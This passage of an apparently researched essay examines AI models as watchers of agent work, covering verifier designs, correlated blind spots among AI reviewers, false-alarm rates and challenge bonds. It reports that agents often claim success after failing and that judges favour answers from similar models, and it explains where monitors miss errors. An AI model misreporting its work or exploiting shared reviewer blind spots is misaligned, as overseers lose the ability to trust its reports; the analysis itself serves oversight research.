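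A long window is much less of a burden when the system lets actions take effect immediately and keeps a way to undo them. The company has to store old versions and the vendor has to leave its deposit in place, but nobody has to wait for the action. A sensible arrangement would hold emails for a few hours before sending them and keep the previous versions of customer records for a month or more.

### Work built on an unconfirmed result

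Long undo windows have a different drawback: other work comes to depend on the result before the window closes. Patil and colleagues warned in 2024 that late feedback lets a system build further on a mistake.

Agents that make long chains of calls have to use results that are still open to challenge. In *AGNT2*, a design for a blockchain on which agents hire each other, Ruan and Zhang (2026) estimate that one agent task involves between 10 and more than 100 calls in a chain, and that agents need answers in under a second to coordinate. They criticize existing challenge windows for carrying over assumptions from human finance. A chain of ten calls would take ten days, and a chain of 100 more than three months, if every call had to wait 24 hours for the previous one to become final. If 1% of the results still open to challenge are wrong, independently of one another, a task that uses ten has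 a 10% chance of relying on at least one error, and a task that uses 100 has a 63% chance.

Errors can also multiply. Suppose each action leads to one further action a day on average, and those lead to others at the same rate. The expected number of affected actions after $t$ days, including the original, is $e^t$. That is about three after one day, 20 after three days and 1,100 after a week. Actions in real databases probably depend on each other less, but finding an error a few hours earlier can save a disproportionate amount of work.

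Unwinding such a chain requires knowing what depended on what. Atomix records what each task reads as well as what it changes. If a task is waiting to settle and an earlier task changes something it has read, Atomix cancels the waiting task. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed this check, the share of error-free runs fell from 84% to 65% in a combined stress test with faults in 10% of tasks. But Atomix tracks only calls that pass through its adapters. If a salesperson reads a wrongly merged record and phones the customer, no log connects the phone call to the merge.

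Restoring the old version can also destroy good work. Suppose that in the six hours before the account manager objected to the merge, one Maria Lopez placed an order and the other changed her phone number. If the system brings back that morning's two records, it loses both changes. To keep them, the data manager has to separate the records and decide which woman made each change. This takes longer than reviewing the merge would have.

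Short holds on irreversible actions can fail for the same reason. Suppose the merge happened at 9 a.m., and at noon the agent wrote a letter using the merged record. With a three-hour hold, the letter goes out at 3 p.m., just as the account manager objects to the merge. Someone who read only the letter might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the record. An irreversible action should therefore wait until every result it relies on is final, which for this letter means 9 a.m. the next day. If that is too long, a person can check the merge early and release the letter the same afternoon.

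## Can AI models serve as the watchers?

Watchers stop checking when a check costs more than it earns them on average, so a cheap enough reviewer would remove the main cause of the verifier's dilemma. AI models can now read an agent's work for far less than a person would charge.

### The case for AI watchers

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes Sauron, an AI checker developed at Scale AI. Sauron searches an agent's log and the files or data the agent changed, and tests each claim against its source before relying on it. Checking 100 personal-assistant tasks with a total of 2,586 requirements cost about \$298, or 12 cents per requirement.

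At 12 cents a check, a watcher who earns \$100 for each catch makes a profit as long as at least one edit in 830 is wrong. At \$1 a check, the threshold was one in 100. The company with the customer database could also pay for the checks itself instead of relying on rewards. If an edit costs as much to check as one of Sauron's requirements, checking all 1,000 daily edits would cost about \$115, compared with 33 hours of a reviewer's time. A program that runs on every edit keeps checking at weekends and when errors are rare, and it avoids the loss of attention that Anthropic's testers had after 50 prompts.

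Using AI models as watchers removes the need for anyone to volunteer, which is a strong argument for it. The argument still depends on whether the model notices bad work, whether it notices errors that other models miss, and how often it objects to good work.

### Choosing an attempt and catching a bad one

Much of the 2026 research on AI verifiers measures how well they pick the best of several attempts at a task. A watcher has a harder job because it usually sees only one result and has to decide whether it is good enough.

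*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) divides the checking into six roles, all played by an AI model. One role lists the claims in the agent's work. Another works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard. A third looks for gaps in those requirements. The other three propose a test for each requirement, run it and review the evidence. An ordinary program then turns the results into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted".

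The team used 445 recorded attempts, five at each of 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. The system ranked a successful attempt first on 80 tasks. A simpler verifier, which scores attempts by reading their transcripts, did so on 74 with the same model and on about 78 in its best published configuration. But all five attempts had succeeded on 50 of the tasks and all five had failed on three, so the ranking could affect the result on only 36. On those, the system ranked a successful attempt first on 30, compared with 24 for the simpler verifier using the same model and about 28 for its best configuration.

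Ties also counted in the verifier's favour. A task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for top rank had passed, so a verifier that ranked all five attempts equally every time would have scored 86 out of 89. A watcher would need to object to all 15 attempts at the three tasks where every attempt failed, and to none of the 250 attempts at the 50 easy tasks. The benchmark score doesn't measure whether a verifier can do either.

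In one case, the verifier caught a faulty program that had passed the benchmark's official tests. The program was supposed to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector, but after trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one on which it failed. In another case, the verifier approved a failed database repair because it used the agent's repaired database as evidence of what the database should contain.

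Sun and colleagues also had the system check an agent's work in progress and report errors for the agent to fix. The agent then completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times as long. Some of the gain may come from the extra work.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, studied longer tasks, such as preparing reports and spreadsheets. The same model makes ten attempts and then checks them. One part of the system investigates claims on which the attempts differ, and another looks for errors in claims that all ten share. A fresh session of the model reviews the findings, picks an attempt and corrects it. The average scores on five benchmarks were:

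| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Best competing selection method | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, with corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Selection alone achieved less than a third of the improvement that always picking the best attempt would have. VeriHarness doesn't score individual attempts, so its results also don't show much about how often a watcher would catch a bad one. It also needs several attempts to compare, which adds to the cost. The team's roughly 26,000 attempts cost over \$100,000, or about \$4 each, so ten cost about \$40. Selection adds \$1.44 per task with Gemini or \$3.92 with Claude. The total is small compared with the cost of an analyst's day, but high for a task like correcting an address.

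Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 runs containing a deliberately inserted fault and 637 clean ones. It flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Sauron did about as well on the agent's own failures, which may be harder to spot than inserted faults. On the 2,586 requirements where people had labelled these failures, it found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of its objections were correct.

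Sauron had a written list of about 26 requirements for each task, such as checking a particular bank account before reporting a total. A reviewer without such a list has to work out what might be wrong. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave AI reviewers 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by different models together found only 57% of the errors. This figure is rough, because the models are no longer the newest and Song acknowledges gaps in the records, but it suggests that much of Sauron's success depends on someone knowing what to check.

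A watcher also needs the log, because agents' own reports are unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents often report success after failing, and that AI judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. When Sanayei and colleagues tested a judge that read only the agent's response, it scored 0.65 on a measure combining missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.96 for Sauron. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the log contained earlier evidence contradicting the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

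Sometimes a watcher doesn't have enough evidence to reach a verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate apps, made no decision on 18% of runs in a phone benchmark and wrongly accepted 7.7% of the failed runs. A "can't tell" answer should extend the challenge window, just like an alert.

### Errors that every reviewer misses

The assumption that one honest watcher is enough holds only if that watcher can detect the error. An AI watcher that shares the agent's blind spot may be honest and still miss it.

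Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of bad edits. If their misses are independent, all five miss a given bad edit with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. With ten bad edits a day, one would get past all of them about every ten months.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are errors that none of the five can see. Those errors are 10% of the total, and adding reviewers never reduces that share. If each reviewer misses a fraction $m$ of errors, and a fraction $s$ of errors is invisible to everyone, then $k$ reviewers all miss a fraction

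$$s + (1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^k.$$

With $m = 0.2$, $s = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, this is just over 10%, so one bad edit a day now gets past all five reviewers. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical misses.

Measured correlations are often about that high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

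Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, taking account of the probability each gives to every answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure rose with the models' ability.

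Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the team accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). A vendor's agent could therefore get an easier review from a watcher built on a related model.

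More recent models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, where independent judges would almost never all be wrong. With an average error correlation $\rho$ of 0.39, the $k = 9$ judges were worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} \approx 2.2$$

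independent ones. Some of the questions were ambiguous even to people, so not every shared "error" was a clear mistake.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

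Using different suppliers therefore gives only limited protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. If two reviewers miss fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss the same error with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When two reviewers each have a 20% miss rate, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.44 to 0.34 reduces their joint misses only from 11% to 9.5%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate while the correlation stays at 0.44 reduces joint misses to 5%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that lowering the correlation helped little, in experiments that inferred a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models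 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly.

A very different model can still be useful. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would be poor voters. But a watcher only needs to notice what the others missed, though using small models this way would produce many more false alarms.

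Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same bad evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* found error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models settling bets, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. However many models read the two Maria Lopez records, none would have the information the account manager got by meeting both women. A second source of information may therefore add more independence than a second model.

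Agreement among attempts is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that when ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at professional tasks all gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. VeriHarness's choice scored 0.6 points above the average attempt on tasks where all the attempts agreed, and 6.1 points above it where they differed. In about 70% of the shared errors that VeriHarness's checker left uncorrected, the checker had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

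Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, which can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. For example, a company could ask separately whether two records belong to the same person and whether they belong to different people. But the test misses shared errors when each model gives wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

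### False alarms and the cost of objecting

Hua and colleagues tested programmed rules for their insurance scheme, which caught 80% of violations and flagged 7.4% of harmless runs. At those rates, about nine in ten flags would be wrong if 1% of outputs were bad. The table compares the rules with Sauron and also includes a lower error rate. It assumes 10,000 outputs and that each checker would perform as well as it did in its own tests.

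| Checker | Bad outputs | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed rules | 1% | 80 | 733 | 9.8% |
| Sauron | 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| Programmed rules | 0.1% | 8 | 739 | 1.1% |
| Sauron | 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 4.6% |

If 1% of outputs are bad, a checker that catches 80% of them must flag no more than 0.8% of good outputs for half its flags to be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI tools that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, one in every six to ten flags from the best tools is correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive tools.

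If a dispute takes ten minutes to decide, the 813 flags from the programmed rules would take an adjudicator 136 hours, and Sauron's 295 would take 49. Reading all 10,000 outputs at two minutes each would take 333 hours, so the flags save work. But an adjudicator who rejects nine objections in ten may start rejecting them by habit, as people do with permission prompts. If the data manager upheld only half of the valid objections, the company would stop 40 of the 100 bad edits instead of 80.

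A second check before the dispute would help. If Sauron reviewed the 813 flags from the rules, it would pass on about 78 true flags and 15 false ones, and the reviews would cost under \$100 at 12 cents each. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, when both may flag the same correct but unusual merge.

Adding AI watchers makes false alarms more common if any one of them can open a dispute. Five watchers that each independently flag 2% of good outputs would flag about 950 of the 9,900 good ones. Requiring at least two to flag the same output would reduce this to about 38, but a watcher could no longer dispute an error that only it detected. A company could require two AI watchers to agree before opening a dispute, but let any person open one alone.

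A challenger's bond makes false alarms expensive for the watcher's operator. Disputing every flag pays only if the bond is small enough compared with the reward. With a \$100 reward and 1% bad outputs, the bond would have to be below \$11 for the programmed rules and \$49 for Sauron. With 0.1% bad outputs, the limit for Sauron falls to about \$5. With a \$50 bond and 1% bad outputs, someone who disputed every flag from the rules would win \$8,000 and lose \$36,650. A sensible operator would dispute only the most certain cases, and the system would approve the other flagged outputs by default. A company should therefore accept flags from its own AI watcher without a bond and measure the false-alarm rate separately.

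### Can a bond motivate a model?

A model doesn't own the money in a bond, so a bond can affect an AI watcher only through the people who run it. They can choose a better model, give it more of the log, keep it running, and set the confidence level required for a challenge.

An operator that receives a flat fee for each check its AI watcher performs earns more by running a smaller model, so the operator faces the verifier's dilemma instead of the model. Re-running a sample of checks, as EigenAI does after a dispute, could show whether the operator used the promised model, and planting errors could show how many the watcher catches.

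Bonds don't make watchers independent, either. If ten operators each post a bond but all choose the most accurate model available, their watchers share the same blind spots. Splitting a reward among everyone who catches the same error gives operators some reason to differ, because a watcher that finds what the others missed keeps the whole reward.

An operator could tell the model in its instructions that a missed error will cost \$1,000. There seems to be no published test of whether this makes a model check more carefully, although one would be easy to run by giving a model the same planted errors with and without the warning. Even if the warning worked, the effect would come from its wording, so the operator could get the same effect without locking up any money.

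An operator could change how a model checks by training it on the outcomes of past disputes. But those outcomes leave out every error that nobody challenged, and the model would learn to predict the adjudicator's rulings, which may be wrong. Sanayei and colleagues warn that when verdicts serve as training rewards, a judge's mistakes can reinforce bad behaviour.

There is better evidence for giving models feedback on known mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study failures that a grader had already marked and write its own checking instructions, without retraining the model. On new tasks, the instructions raised its scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another compared with having none, and they outperformed a set written by people. Paying experts to label an agent's past mistakes would therefore probably improve an AI watcher more than asking the watcher's operator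 for a larger bond.
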